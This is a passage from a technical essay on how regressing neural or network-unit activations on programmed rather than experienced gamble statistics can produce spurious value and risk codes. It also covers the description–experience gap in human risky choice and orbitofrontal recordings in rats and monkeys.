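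Experienced skewness is also not centred on nominal skewness, so the error is not of the Berkson type. Two gambles that pay with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.025 have nominal skewnesses of 2.67 and 6.1. After 20 draws, 12% of agents have seen no win from the first gamble and 60% have seen none from the second. If a unit codes experienced skewness perfectly and has zero activation when all the outcomes were equal, its average activation is 2.4 for the first gamble and 1.5 for the second, so its slope on nominal skewness is negative. If the researcher drops the agents that saw no win, average activation is higher for the second gamble, but only by 1.0, while the nominal skewnesses differ by 3.4.

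### When Berkson error does cause bias

*Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) describes the general view that Berkson error causes no bias as only "sometimes true". Regressing on the nominal mean is inefficient, but the slope is unbiased if the luck averages zero for every gamble, the unit responds linearly, and no other regressor in the model shares the luck. When one of these conditions fails, a unit that codes only value can have a nonzero coefficient on variance. With too few independent cases, this can also happen by chance even when all the conditions hold.

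### Adaptive sampling gives variance a negative coefficient

Under adaptive sampling, the hot stove effect lowers experienced means below nominal means on average, and more so for riskier gambles. A unit that codes the experienced mean will therefore respond less to the riskier of two gambles with the same nominal mean. Regressing its activity on nominal mean and nominal variance gives the variance a negative coefficient.

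The three-draw example from Nie and colleagues, with two options that pay 1 or 0, shows this exactly. The bias of the first option's sample mean is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, and μ₁(1 − μ₁) is that option's variance. Suppose the researcher varies μ₁ from gamble to gamble and always pairs it with a rival that pays half the time. The average activation is then

nominal mean − 0.25 × nominal variance.

Economists use this formula for a risk-averse investor, who values an asset at its mean minus a penalty for variance. The agent has computed only a plain average of its outcomes, but a researcher could reasonably report that the unit codes risk-adjusted value.

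The penalty is much smaller when an agent explores more. Under UCB1, with two tied options that pay between 0 and 1 and 1,000 draws in total, the bias formula from Wang and colleagues gives a coefficient of about −0.012 on variance. For an option that pays 1 or 0 with equal odds, the bias is 0.13 standard errors, too small to detect in one agent. With about 220 agents, however, the average would be two standard errors below the true mean, so adding agents makes the researcher more certain of a risk code that doesn't exist.

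Shin and colleagues found an upward bias when an experiment stops after good results, and this bias can reverse the sign of the coefficient on nominal variance. If the researcher probes each agent at its first win, with gambles that pay 1 with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the coefficient is about +0.57, and the same unit would look like a code for risk seeking. In both cases the false coefficient disappears if the researcher uses the experienced mean as the regressor, because the unit follows that mean exactly.

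### A curved response to value can look like a response to risk

Units in a neural network seldom respond to value in a straight line. If a unit's activation is a smooth function f of the experienced mean, then over many agents its average for a gamble with nominal mean m is approximately

f(m) + ½f″(m) × v/n,

where f″ is the curvature of f. Lucky and unlucky agents no longer cancel out. If the curve bends upwards, a lucky agent's activation rises by more than an unlucky agent's falls, so riskier gambles produce a higher average. If the response levels off at high values, riskier gambles produce a lower one.

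Many artificial networks use rectified units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. A unit with its threshold at an experienced mean of 1 does not activate for a safe option that always gives a reward of 1. The running example has the same nominal mean, but after 20 draws it produces an average activation of 0.26, because 32% of agents have an experienced mean above 1 and the unit outputs zero, not a negative value, for the rest. After five draws the average is 0.59. This extra activation fades as the agent draws more, whereas a signal that encoded variance would not.

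Some gamble sets produce a false risk code from curvature even when the agent knows the odds perfectly. A gamble that pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean m = 10p and variance v = 10m − m². Any quadratic function of the mean is therefore a linear combination of mean and variance, plus a constant, so no regression on this set can distinguish curvature in the mean from a response to variance. If a unit codes the square of the experienced mean after n draws, its average activation is m² + v/n, which equals 10m − (1 − 1/n)v. After 20 draws the variance coefficient is −0.95, with −1 coming from the design of the set and 0.05 from luck in the draws.

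Adding the square of the nominal mean to the model helps when the set allows it, but the v/n term remains. Estimates of the curve can also be wrong. In simulations of curved dose–response relationships, *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* found that most of the methods it tested overestimated the quadratic coefficient, which could make the response look more curved than it was.

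### Nominal mean with experienced variance

A researcher might use the nominal mean because it is readily available, but compute the variance from the agent's log because variance is hard to learn. This mixture can produce a very strong false risk code, because the same draws determine both the experienced variance and the difference between the experienced and nominal means.

Zhang, in *Covariance of Sample Mean and Sample Standard Deviation*, gives the exact covariance:

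Cov(sample mean, sample variance) = μ₃/n,

where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the true mean. For the running example this is 72/20, or 3.6. The formula applies to the version of the sample variance that divides by n − 1. Experienced variance divides by n, which reduces the covariance to 3.42 and leaves the correlation unchanged.

Every gamble in the main example has a nominal variance of 9, so there are no differences in risk to code. The nominal mean explains 69% of the variation in the unit, and luck accounts for the other 31%. But experienced variance has a correlation of 0.99 with that luck. Adding it to the model raises R² from 0.69 to more than 0.99 and gives experienced variance a coefficient of 0.13. An extra win raises the experienced mean by 0.5 and the experienced variance by roughly 4, and the regression attributes the increase in the mean to the increase in variance,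 so the unit appears to code value and risk almost perfectly.

Using the standard deviation instead doesn't help. Zhang shows that in large samples its correlation with the sample mean is the skewness divided by √(K − 1), where K is the kurtosis, and this value doesn't depend on the number of draws. For two-outcome gambles, K − 1 equals the squared skewness, so the correlation tends to 1 or −1 unless the odds are even. The correlation can be weaker for gambles with more outcomes.

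A similar pattern, called Taylor's law, appears in ecology and demography, where the variance of population counts tends to follow a power of their mean. *Spatial and temporal autocorrelations affect Taylor's law for US county populations* reports a proof by Cohen and Xu that random samples from a single skewed, nonnegative distribution are enough to produce it. In the same way, if many agents sample the same gamble, those with higher experienced means will tend to have higher experienced variances.

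The covariance also makes experienced means and variances correlated when the nominal ones are not. Suppose the researcher has made the nominal means and variances uncorrelated in the set where half the gambles have a variance of 6 and half have 12. After 20 draws per gamble, the experienced means and variances have a correlation of about 0.48. Mixing equal numbers of right-skewed and left-skewed gambles would lower the overall correlation, because their covariances have opposite signs.

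If the researcher includes both experienced statistics as regressors, this correlation makes the estimates less precise but doesn't create a false code, because the experienced mean already accounts for the unit. A false code can arise when the control variable is an imperfect measure of the real cause. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. In one simulated set of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature eliminated the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a significant correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions with the ratings as the control, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time.

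Westfall and Yarkoni also show that larger samples make this worse. When a predictor and a control each have a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, the false positive rate should be 5%, but in their calculations it ranges from 7% for 30 cases with strong relationships to 25% for 30,000 cases with weak ones. The nominal mean in the main example has a similar weakness as a control, since it captures only 69% of the variation in the experienced mean.

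The same covariance causes a false code when the agent knows the odds and the researcher uses only experienced statistics. If the unit codes the nominal mean, the experienced mean measures it with classical error. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that error in one regressor also tends to bias the coefficients of the others, and that this bias grows with the error. In the main example, the regression can use each sample's experienced variance to estimate how lucky the sample was, and subtract that luck from the experienced mean. The experienced variance therefore gets a coefficient of −0.13, the reverse of its coefficient in the mixed model, which makes the unit look risk averse.

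### One history recorded many times

Even with a fixed number of draws and a unit that responds linearly, the luck averages out only over many histories, and a single agent has one history for each gamble. If the researcher freezes the agent's weights after training and records the unit's activations for 12 gambles, the luck in each gamble's activation is the same in every recording.

Those 12 pieces of luck will correlate to some extent with any nominal statistic by chance. For 12 pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, the correlation exceeds 0.58 in size 5% of the time. A test that counts 12 cases allows for this. But if the researcher records each gamble 1,000 times and enters all 12,000 recordings as separate cases, the threshold for significance falls to about 0.018, and the chance correlation between luck and the nominal statistic will exceed that in size about 96% of the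 time. Even if the recordings contain as much random noise as luck, more than nine in ten such analyses will show a significant effect of nominal variance in a unit that codes only value.

The extra recordings reduce the noise in the activation for each gamble, but they contain no new outcomes. Recording more units from the same agent doesn't help either. If 500 units code the same experienced mean, they all reflect the same luck and will show the same false relationship with variance, which could easily be mistaken for a widespread population code. Only new gambles or agents with separate histories provide independent outcomes.

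### What activations can contain beyond the agent's record

The examples so far assume a particular kind of unit. A more general argument covers any unit in any agent that learns only by sampling. The programmed odds affect which outcomes the agent receives, and these outcomes affect its activations:

programmed odds → full record → activations.

The full record consists of the agent's choices, the outcomes of all the gambles, any cues and anything else the agent has received. If the odds have no other path to the activations, agents with the same record have the same activations, apart from differences due to starting weights and random noise, which are unrelated to the odds. The activations are therefore conditionally independent of the odds given the record. Once a model has made full use of the record, adding the nominal statistics cannot improve its predictions of the activations.

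A closely related idea in research on measurement error is non-differential error. Sherlock and colleagues explain that an error is non-differential if the measured value adds no information about the response once the true value is known. They cite a heart disease study in which this condition failed. Its analysts used total cholesterol as a substitute for one type, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol. Total cholesterol still predicted heart disease after they had accounted for LDL cholesterol, so it carried information of its own and was not just a noisy measure of LDL cholesterol.

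In practice a researcher summarises the record before using it. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. For gambles with two known payoffs, the number of wins and the number of draws for each gamble are sufficient for the odds, so the order of the outcomes adds no information about them. Even if an agent gives recent outcomes more weight, then, nominal statistics add nothing, on average, to a model that makes full use of these counts. This also holds under adaptive sampling if the agent's choices depend only on its record and on unrelated randomness.

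The nominal mean therefore gains a false role when the log is incomplete, not when the agent is forgetful. Suppose an agent has drawn a gamble 200 times and its unit codes the plain average of all 200 outcomes, but the researcher has logged only the last 20. The activation is then 0.1 times the mean of the logged outcomes plus 0.9 times the mean of the 180 missing ones. The nominal mean is the best available guess for the missing part, so a regression with both means gives the logged mean a coefficient of 0.1 and the nominal mean a coefficient of 0.9. The agent appears to know the nominal mean and almost ignore its experience, even though its unit codes only outcomes it has experienced.

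A summary of the agent's experience can also omit the number of draws. A Bayesian agent moves further from its prior after more draws, and an experienced mean close to the nominal mean suggests a large sample. If the model contains only the experienced mean, adding the nominal mean may therefore improve the fit by acting as a proxy for sample size. For similar reasons, adding the nominal mean can improve a linear model of a curved response.

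If the researcher can rule out these gaps and the result is not due to chance, information about the odds must have reached the agent some other way. An option's colour might correlate with its odds, and the agent might have learned this from other gambles in training. A language model might have the odds in its prompt. A network trained on a family of gambles can learn what payoffs are typical, store this in its weights, and apply it to a new gamble. That knowledge comes from earlier outcomes, so the full record has to include them.

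Significant coefficients on both means are therefore poor evidence that an agent stores both. Westfall and Yarkoni examined the same inference in psychology, where researchers often conclude that two measures reflect different things because each predicts an outcome after controlling for the other. They assumed that both were noisy measures of one thing, each with a reliability of 0.8, and that this thing had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, both measures were significant more than 65% of the time. In the example with the incomplete log, the logged mean and the nominal mean are likewise imperfect measures of one quantity, the average of 200 outcomes.

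### Decoding a true probability

A probe that accurately predicts programmed probabilities doesn't show that the agent has learned them. An agent that has only counted its wins would give the same result, because the win frequency it observes is correlated with the programmed probability.

Suppose the win probabilities in an experiment are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit codes the observed frequency of wins after n draws. The probe's expected R² for the true probability is n/(n + 2), which is 0.71 after five draws and 0.91 after 20. A score as high as 0.91 on held-out gambles can therefore come from the observed counts alone.

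The probe can even be more accurate than the agent. Trained on many gambles, it learns the best linear prediction from the observed frequency, which is

(wins + 1) / (draws + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, the Bayesian estimate under a uniform prior on the probability. After five draws, its average squared error is 29% lower than that of the observed frequency. The improvement comes from how the true probabilities are spread, which the probe learns from the researcher's training labels but the agent may not know.

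The correction also creates an apparent distortion. After five draws, gambles with a true probability of 0.1 decode to 0.21 on average, and those with a true probability of 0.9 decode to 0.79. On a graph, the agent would seem to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, as many people do when they choose from stated odds, even though the observed frequencies in its activations have no such bias.

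If agents knew the true win probabilities, those with the same record but different odds would have different activations. Suppose two agents have each drawn a gamble 20 times without a win, and the true win probability is 0.1 for one agent's gamble and 0.025 for the other's. If these draws are their only source of information, their activations cannot reflect the difference in odds, and the probe will output 1/22, or about 0.045, for both.

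## Experiments on human choice scored with experienced probabilities

Psychologists who model how people choose between gambles they have sampled must decide whether to use the nominal probabilities or the frequencies each person saw. In one well-known experiment, this decision reversed the conclusion. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) concluded that people who learn the odds by sampling choose as if they give rare events too little weight. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, scored the same choices with the frequencies each person had seen and concluded that people give rare events too much weight, as they do when they read the odds.

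### Six choices, stated or sampled

Hertwig and colleagues gave students six problems, each a choice between two options. One group read the payoffs and probabilities. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each press showed one outcome from that option. Sampling was free and earned nothing, and people could press either button as often as they liked. They then chose one option to play once for real money. The median number of draws was 15 per problem, or seven or eight per option.

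Since bad draws cost nothing, they gave people little reason to avoid a button, and such avoidance causes the hot stove effect. But people took small samples and decided for themselves when to stop.

*The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (Hau, Pleskac and colleagues, 2008) repeated the experiment and also listed the original group's choices after sampling. The table compares these with the choices of people who read the odds. Each risky option pays either the listed payoff or 0.

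| Problem | Option with higher mean | Other option | Chose higher mean, odds stated | Chose higher mean, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (probability 0.8) | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 4 (0.2) | 3 (0.25) | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | −3 for sure | −32 (0.1) | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | −3 for sure | −4 (0.8) | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 32 (0.1) | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 32 (0.025) | 3 (0.25) | 64% | 12% |

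In all six problems, samplers chose as if the rare event mattered less than it did to people who read the odds. In problem 5, 48% of people who read the odds gave up a sure 3 for a 10% chance of 32, but only 20% of samplers did. In problem 3, the rare event is a large loss, and samplers were much more willing to risk it. Problem 1 also fits the pattern, because its rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing. The difference between the two groups is known as the description–experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues called for two different theories of risky choice to explain it.

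### Prospect theory with two sets of probabilities

The theory they had in mind for stated odds was prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 and Tversky and Kahneman revised in 1992. It replaces each payoff *x* with a subjective value v(*x*) and each probability *p* with a decision weight w(*p*). A gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise is worth w(*p*) × v(*x*), and people choose the option that is worth more. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for gains are

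v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 and w(*p*) = *p*^0.61 / (*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

The weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, turning 0.1 into 0.19 and 0.8 into 0.61. The function for losses has the same form, but its parameter is 0.69 instead of 0.61, and the values of losses are negative.

Under prospect theory, the gamble in problem 5 is worth 0.186 × 21.1, or 3.9, and the sure 3 is worth 2.6. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the gamble, but 80% of samplers chose the sure 3. However, for a sampler who pressed the gamble's button eight times and saw only zeros, the observed probability of the 32 was 0. With that probability, the gamble is worth nothing, and the theory predicts that the sampler will choose the sure 3.

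Fox and Hadar obtained the original record of draws and worked out the outcome frequencies each participant had seen. They then counted how many choices agreed with prospect theory under these experienced probabilities and under the nominal ones, using Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates for both.

| Problem | Odds stated | Sampled, nominal probabilities | Sampled, experienced frequencies |
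|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 12% | 56% |
| 2 | 64% | 44% | 76% |
| 3 | 64% | 28% | 68% |
| 4 | 72% | 44% | 52% |
| 5 | 48% | 20% | 84% |
| 6 | 64% | 12% | 76% |
| Average | 63% | 27% | 69% |

The last two columns score the same set of choices. Prospect theory did worse than chance when scored with nominal probabilities, but with experienced frequencies it did slightly better than it had for people who read the odds. Hau and colleagues repeated the calculation and got 67% instead of 69%. They could not explain the discrepancy, but it does not affect the argument.

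Problem 6 shows why the scores changed so much. Suppose 100 people draw each option eight times. About 82 of them never see the 32, which has a 2.5% chance on each draw (0.975^8 ≈ 0.82), and only about 10 never see the 3, which has a 25% chance. About 73 therefore see the 3 but never the 32, so they are choosing between nothing and a possible 3. Choosing the possible 3 is sensible, but scoring with nominal probabilities counts it as underweighting a prize they did not know existed.

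### From seen frequencies to believed ones

People might also have misjudged the frequencies they saw. Fox and Hadar therefore separated three possible sources of apparent underweighting: the difference between nominal and experienced probabilities (sampling error), the difference between experienced and judged probabilities, and the weight people give judged probabilities when they choose. For an agent, the second source is the difference between the experienced statistic and the agent's estimate.

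They repeated the experiment with 46 students, who also recalled the outcomes of each option and estimated their probabilities. The choice came before the judgement in half of the design and after it in the other half. The median correlation between judged and experienced probabilities was 0.97, and the median error was 6 percentage points. The wide range of probabilities in the experiment helps to produce this high correlation, but the correlation was still 0.84 among options with probabilities between 0.025 and 0.25. When scored with nominal probabilities, 60% of choices violated prospect theory, but 63% agreed with it when scored with each person's own judged probabilities.

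Hau and colleagues also asked for estimates and found somewhat larger errors, averaging 8.5 points in one study and 6.6 in another. People slightly overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. These errors should make rare events more influential, so they cannot explain why samplers seem to neglect rare events.

### How strongly the reanalysis supports prospect theory

Fox and Hadar's scores are strong evidence that sampling error produced much of the original gap. They are weaker evidence that people overweight the rare events they do see, because almost any other theory would also predict many of the choices that agreed with prospect theory.

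Problem 5, which 25 people sampled, gives a way to check this. Five chose the gamble and 20 chose the sure 3, and 21 of these choices agreed with prospect theory under experienced frequencies. Since only five people chose the gamble, at least 16 of the 21 chose the sure 3, as the theory predicted. With the standard estimates, the theory predicts the sure 3 only if the 32 came up in less than about 4.5% of draws. Anyone who drew the gamble 22 times or fewer could meet that condition only if the 32 never came up. Nearly all of these 16 people must therefore have been comparing 3 with an option that had always paid nothing, and any theory in which people prefer more money to less also predicts that they would choose the 3.

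Hau and colleagues also fitted the parameters of prospect theory to the original choices instead of taking them from research on stated odds. The share of choices predicted rose from 67% to 82%, and the exponents in the weighting function became 0.99 for gains and 0.93 for losses. An exponent of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged, so the fitted function left experienced frequencies almost unaltered. A rule that chose the option with the higher experienced mean, without any weighting, did nearly as well.

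However, a model fitted to a set of choices has an advantage in predicting those choices. When Hau and colleagues tested the models on 732 new choices, the fitted version predicted 69% correctly, the experienced mean 68% and standard prospect theory 66%. These differences are too small to favour any of the three. A rule that ignores probability and picks the option with the highest payoff seen also reached 69%, but its predictions matched the fitted model's only about 70% of the time, so different people may follow different rules.

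Hertwig and colleagues' original claim also remains true as they meant it. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) point out in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that the claim was that people behave as if they underweight rare events relative to the nominal probabilities. Hertwig and colleagues did not address how people weight the frequencies they saw. An insurer who wants to know whether customers will neglect a rare flood may care most about behaviour relative to the nominal probabilities, but a researcher studying how people process their experience needs to know how they weight the frequencies they saw.

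### The gap in 80 data sets

Wulff and colleagues collected the raw data from almost every experiment in which people sampled freely and then made a single choice. These 80 data sets contain 45,239 choices by 4,400 people. The researchers compared them with 31,353 choices by 2,208 people who read the odds instead of sampling.

They measured the gap in two ways. The first measure is how often people chose the option that a person who neglects rare events would prefer. People who sampled the outcomes chose it 9.7 percentage points more often than people who read the odds, and the difference was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets. The second measure is how often choices agreed with prospect theory under nominal probabilities. Samplers' choices agreed 13.4 points less often, and the difference was in the expected direction in 29 of 35 data sets. The two measures make the same prediction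 for only 67% of sampled choices, so a study's result can depend on which one it uses.

When people could decide when to stop sampling, they took a median of 20 draws across both options. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared in the person's sample. Experienced frequencies matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases. Exact matches are necessarily rare, since an observed frequency can equal 0.1 only if the number of draws is a multiple of 10. The missed outcomes, however, are a serious problem for scoring these choices with nominal probabilities.

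Small samples also tend to exaggerate the difference between options. The median difference between the two experienced means was about 40% of the larger mean, compared with 19% for the true means of the gambles that other people read about. This made the better option easier to identify. People who read the odds chose the option with the higher mean about 55% of the time. People who sampled chose the option with the higher experienced mean 66% of the time if they had seen every outcome, and 89% if they had missed one.

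The gap averaged about 20 points when one option was safe and 7.5 when both were risky. With a safe option, it also grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options are risky, each may have a rare event that people neglect, so the effects can cancel. Some choices also cannot reveal a gap, because neglecting rare events and overweighting them lead people to pick the same option. Wulff and colleagues found this in 40% of choices between two risky options and 13% of choices with a safe one.

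### Larger samples and samples that match the odds

If sampling error were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear once people had seen accurate frequencies. Hau and colleagues tested this by making samples larger. In their first study, students drew a median of 11 times per problem. In the second, they could win ten times as much money, and the median rose to 33. In the third, they had to draw 100 times.

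| | Median draws | Rare event never seen | Chose the option that the rare event favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds stated | – | – | 59% |
| Study 1 | 11 | 50% | 34% |
| Study 2 | 33 | 25% | 46% |
| Study 3 | 100 | 10% | 44% |

Tripling the sample cut the gap from 25 points to 13. Tripling it again had no further effect, even though the median difference between experienced and nominal probabilities fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points. All three studies used the same comparison group, so their results are not independent. That group answered online and under a different payment scheme, but Hau and colleagues report that the original laboratory group would have led to the same conclusion.

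Other experimenters more tightly controlled what people saw. In a yoked design, each person in the description group reads the frequencies that a particular sampler saw, so both people have the same numbers. Wulff and colleagues list the results of several methods.

| Method | Gaps reported, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher payments, which lead to more sampling | 13 |
| A large fixed number of draws | 15, 15 and 20 |
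| The same, drawn without replacement so that frequencies are exact | 19 and 23 |
| Draws that a computer arranges to match the odds | 4 and 26 |
| Yoked descriptions | 5 and 10 |
| Only choices where the sample happened to match the odds | 4 |

In experiments that fix or arrange the draws, the weighted average gap is 14.8 points. These experiments mostly offer a safe option, and the usual gap for such choices is about 20 points. On that rough comparison, removing sampling error eliminates about a quarter of the gap. The 14.8-point average is larger than the overall gap of 9.7, but this isn't evidence that removing sampling error widens the gap, because the overall figure isn't limited to choices with a safe option.

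Each method has a weakness. If a sampler never saw the 32, the yoked description offers a choice between a sure 0 and a sure 3, and both people will take the 3. Such cases shrink the gap but provide no evidence about how people treat probabilities. A fixed number of draws prevents people from stopping when they feel ready. Drawing without replacement makes each outcome depend on the earlier ones.

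Wulff and colleagues avoided these difficulties by searching their whole collection for samples that happened to be accurate. They accepted a sample if the observed frequency of the nonzero payoff was within a tenth of its true probability, so 9% to 11% counted as accurate when the true probability was 10%. This left 3,681 choices, about 9% of those they searched. The gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six choice problems that had at least 40 accurate samples.

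However, selecting choices based on accurate samples overrepresents people who sampled a lot, because a prize with a probability of 2.5% can meet this standard of accuracy only after at least 37 draws. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants and studies, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Sampling the whole deck

People whose sample matches the odds exactly still don't know that it matches. Some experimenters have therefore let people draw every item in a finite set, so that the sampled frequencies are the odds. Barron and Ursino (2013) still found a gap in a design of this kind. Aydogan and Gao (2020) had people draw every ball from an urn and allowed them to take notes. These people overweighted rare events, but less than people who read the odds. Later authors have cited this result both as a gap that persists without sampling error and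 as a gap that is not statistically significant.

A larger experiment with 198 people separated several possible causes by changing the procedure one step at a time. One group read the composition of a 40-card deck. A second drew all 40 cards, knew that these were the whole deck, and had a record of the draws on screen while choosing. A third did the same without the record. A fourth had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck. The last group drew only 18 of the 40 cards, so the frequencies it saw could not match the deck exactly.

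Across all sampling groups, people chose in line with overweighting rare events 9.35 percentage points less often than people who read the odds, close to the average in the meta-analysis. None of the groups that saw the whole deck differed significantly from the group that read its composition. The clear difference came from people who drew 18 cards and saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. This favours Fox and Hadar, though with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 5 or 10 points.

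The experimenters also calculated decision weights from the sure amount that each person considered as good as each gamble. People who saw the whole deck overweighted rare events, as prospect theory predicts. But the group without a record gave rare prizes significantly less weight than the group that read the odds. The simple count of choices had been too coarse to establish this difference. Everyone in the group without a record had seen outcomes in exact proportion to the odds, so the likely causes are imperfect memory and people's distrust of their memory.

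### Reading someone else's sample

Sampling differs from description in two ways. People experience the draws, and they get evidence about the probability instead of being told it. Suppose one option pays 2 for sure and another pays 12 or 0. The risky option has the higher mean if its chance of paying 12 is more than one in six. A person who reads that the chance is 20% knows that the risky option has the higher mean, while a person who has seen one win in five draws has observed the same rate but is much less certain. If every probability was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 26% chance that the safe option has the higher mean.

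Two experiments from 2022, one with 214 students and one with 299 online workers, used three groups to separate these differences. The first group drew its own samples, the second read a record of those samples, and the third read the sample frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. All three groups knew the possible payoffs, and the samplers could see their past draws. The analysis left out cases where the sampler made fewer than five draws or never saw one of the risky option's outcomes. This exclusion removes the trivial choices that weaken other yoked designs.

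About a third of the gap was between people who read a sample and people who read probabilities, so it came from the uncertainty of the evidence. The other two-thirds was between people who drew a sample and people who read the same sample, though this difference was not statistically significant in either experiment alone. Both groups with samples also responded to how strongly the sample favoured one option, more than the group that read probabilities did. An observed frequency of 20% therefore affects choice differently after five draws than after 50, and a regression on the frequency alone misses this.

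### Disagreement between fitted weights

Researchers who fit a weighting function to the choices people make after sampling outcomes have not settled whether people overweight or underweight the frequencies they see. Wulff and colleagues count 14 analyses that found overweighting, 12 that found underweighting, three that found weaker overweighting than with stated odds, one that found nearly linear weights and two without a clear answer. Glöckner and colleagues found mild overweighting in one data set, but Markant and colleagues found underweighting in the same data when they modelled people's sampling together with their choices.

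The type of choice may explain part of the disagreement. In Wulff and colleagues' own fits, the weights for sampled choices were close to linear when one option was safe, but showed the same overweighting as choices from stated odds when both options were risky. Wulff and colleagues advise caution about these fits because most of the experiments used too few kinds of gamble to separate the weight people give to a probability from the value they give to a payoff. A probe has the same problem when its gamble set does not separate its regressors.

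### What remains after changing the regressor

When a sample matches the odds, the nominal and experienced frequencies are equal, so switching from one to the other cannot explain any gap that remains. The gap must arise after sampling, either in how people estimate the odds from their draws or in how they use that estimate to choose.

One candidate is recency, the extra weight that people may give to later draws. Wulff and colleagues found that the later half of a sample predicted the final choice better than the earlier half, but only when people decided for themselves when to stop. The effect disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, even though those samples were usually longer and people had more to forget. This is probably because people who can choose when to stop do so soon after a run of draws that favours one option, so the last draws agree with the choice even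 if the person weighted all draws equally. A researcher who fitted a learning rate to such data could therefore mistake the effect of when people stopped for forgetting.

Another approach is to ask people for their probability estimates and use these as the regressor, but the results are mixed. Wulff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jarvstad and colleagues (2013) in which people seemed to underweight rare events when the analysis used experienced frequencies, but to overweight them when it used people's own judgements. Ungemach and colleagues (2009) found underweighting with both measures. When Hau and colleagues replaced experienced frequencies with stated estimates in standard prospect theory, its predictions became 7 points less accurate in one study and 3 points more accurate in the other. Stated estimates are a noisy measure of the estimates people use, so they aren't necessarily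 a better regressor than the record of people's draws.

Individual choices also vary for reasons that no regressor will explain. Prospect theory agreed with only 63% of choices even when people had read the exact odds. With experienced frequencies, it failed to predict 31% of sampled choices, but those misses are not in themselves a sign that the frequencies are the wrong regressor. The gap in accurate samples is better evidence that something is missing, because it is a difference between group averages, where much of this individual variation cancels out.

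## Brain recordings and the regressors used for learned value and risk

Neuroscientists who look for value and risk in the brain also have to choose their regressors. Some use the probabilities they programmed into the task. Others use the estimates a simple learning model would compute from the outcomes each animal or person received.

### Programmed probabilities in rats and monkeys

In *Differential coding of uncertain reward in rat insular and orbitofrontal cortex*, Jo and Jung (2016) taught three rats that five tones predicted water with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On each trial, a rat held its nose in a hole for a second while a tone played, then went to a spout to check for water. They recorded 156 neurons in the anterior insular cortex and 201 in the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that earlier studies had linked to risky choice. They regressed each neuron's firing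 rate on value, measured as the programmed probability *p*, and on risk, measured as the standard deviation of the outcome, √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

While the tone played, 23% of the orbitofrontal neurons responded to value and 13% to risk, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In the insula, 12% responded to value and 9% to risk. Value and risk are uncorrelated across these five probabilities, so a neuron whose response varies linearly with one will not appear to code the other.

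A neuron can appear to code risk in the regression when it is responding to something else. Of the 27 orbitofrontal neurons that seemed to code risk during the tone, 23 were fitted better by a model with a special response to the tone that guaranteed water. Such a neuron signals certain reward rather than a graded amount of risk, yet value and risk together would explain 87% of the variation in its responses to the five tones, with a negative coefficient on risk. Jo and Jung first noticed the pattern by eye, then fitted the alternative model to see how common it was. That model had no such advantage for the insular neurons.

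*Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons* (O'Neill and Schultz, 2018) recorded 170 neurons in two monkeys. The cues were horizontal bars whose height showed an amount of juice. One bar meant the monkey would get that amount for certain, and two bars meant an equal chance of either amount. The sure amounts were 0.18, 0.3 and 0.42 ml. The three gambles all had a mean of 0.3 ml, with standard deviations of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 ml. Of the 126 neurons that responded to the cues, 42 coded the nominal mean, 21 the probability and 13 the risk.

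These gambles were partly described, because the monkeys saw the possible amounts on every trial. The result for probability is also weaker than it looks, because probability was 0.5 for every gamble and 1 for every sure amount. A neuron that only distinguished two bars from one would therefore appear to encode probability. If the six cues were equally common, probability and risk had a correlation of −0.80, although O'Neill and Schultz say that the two varied independently.

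Many of the neurons that coded the mean responded to the gambles much as they did to a guaranteed 0.3 ml of juice, an amount that no gamble ever delivered. O'Neill and Schultz conclude that the neurons represent a theoretical value. But the average amount of juice a monkey had received from a gamble would also be close to 0.3 ml, so the result fits an experienced mean equally well.

### Did long training make nominal values a fair substitute?

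The answer depends on the gambles as well as the amount of training. Each of Jo and Jung's sessions began with a reminder block of 30 trials for each uncertain tone and 10 for each certain one, followed by the 200 trials they analysed. If a rat remembered only the reminder block but averaged it perfectly, the maximum R² allowed by chance variation in the outcomes would be above 0.95 for both value and risk. Chance has little effect here because the probabilities range from 0 to 1 and none of the uncertain outcomes is rare.

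The monkeys' gambles were an even easier case for nominal risk because their two outcomes were equally likely, so a small error in the observed frequency hardly changes the variance. After 20 draws, the experienced standard deviation is on average about 2.5% below the nominal value. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well nominal risk would work for a gamble with a rare win, like the running example.

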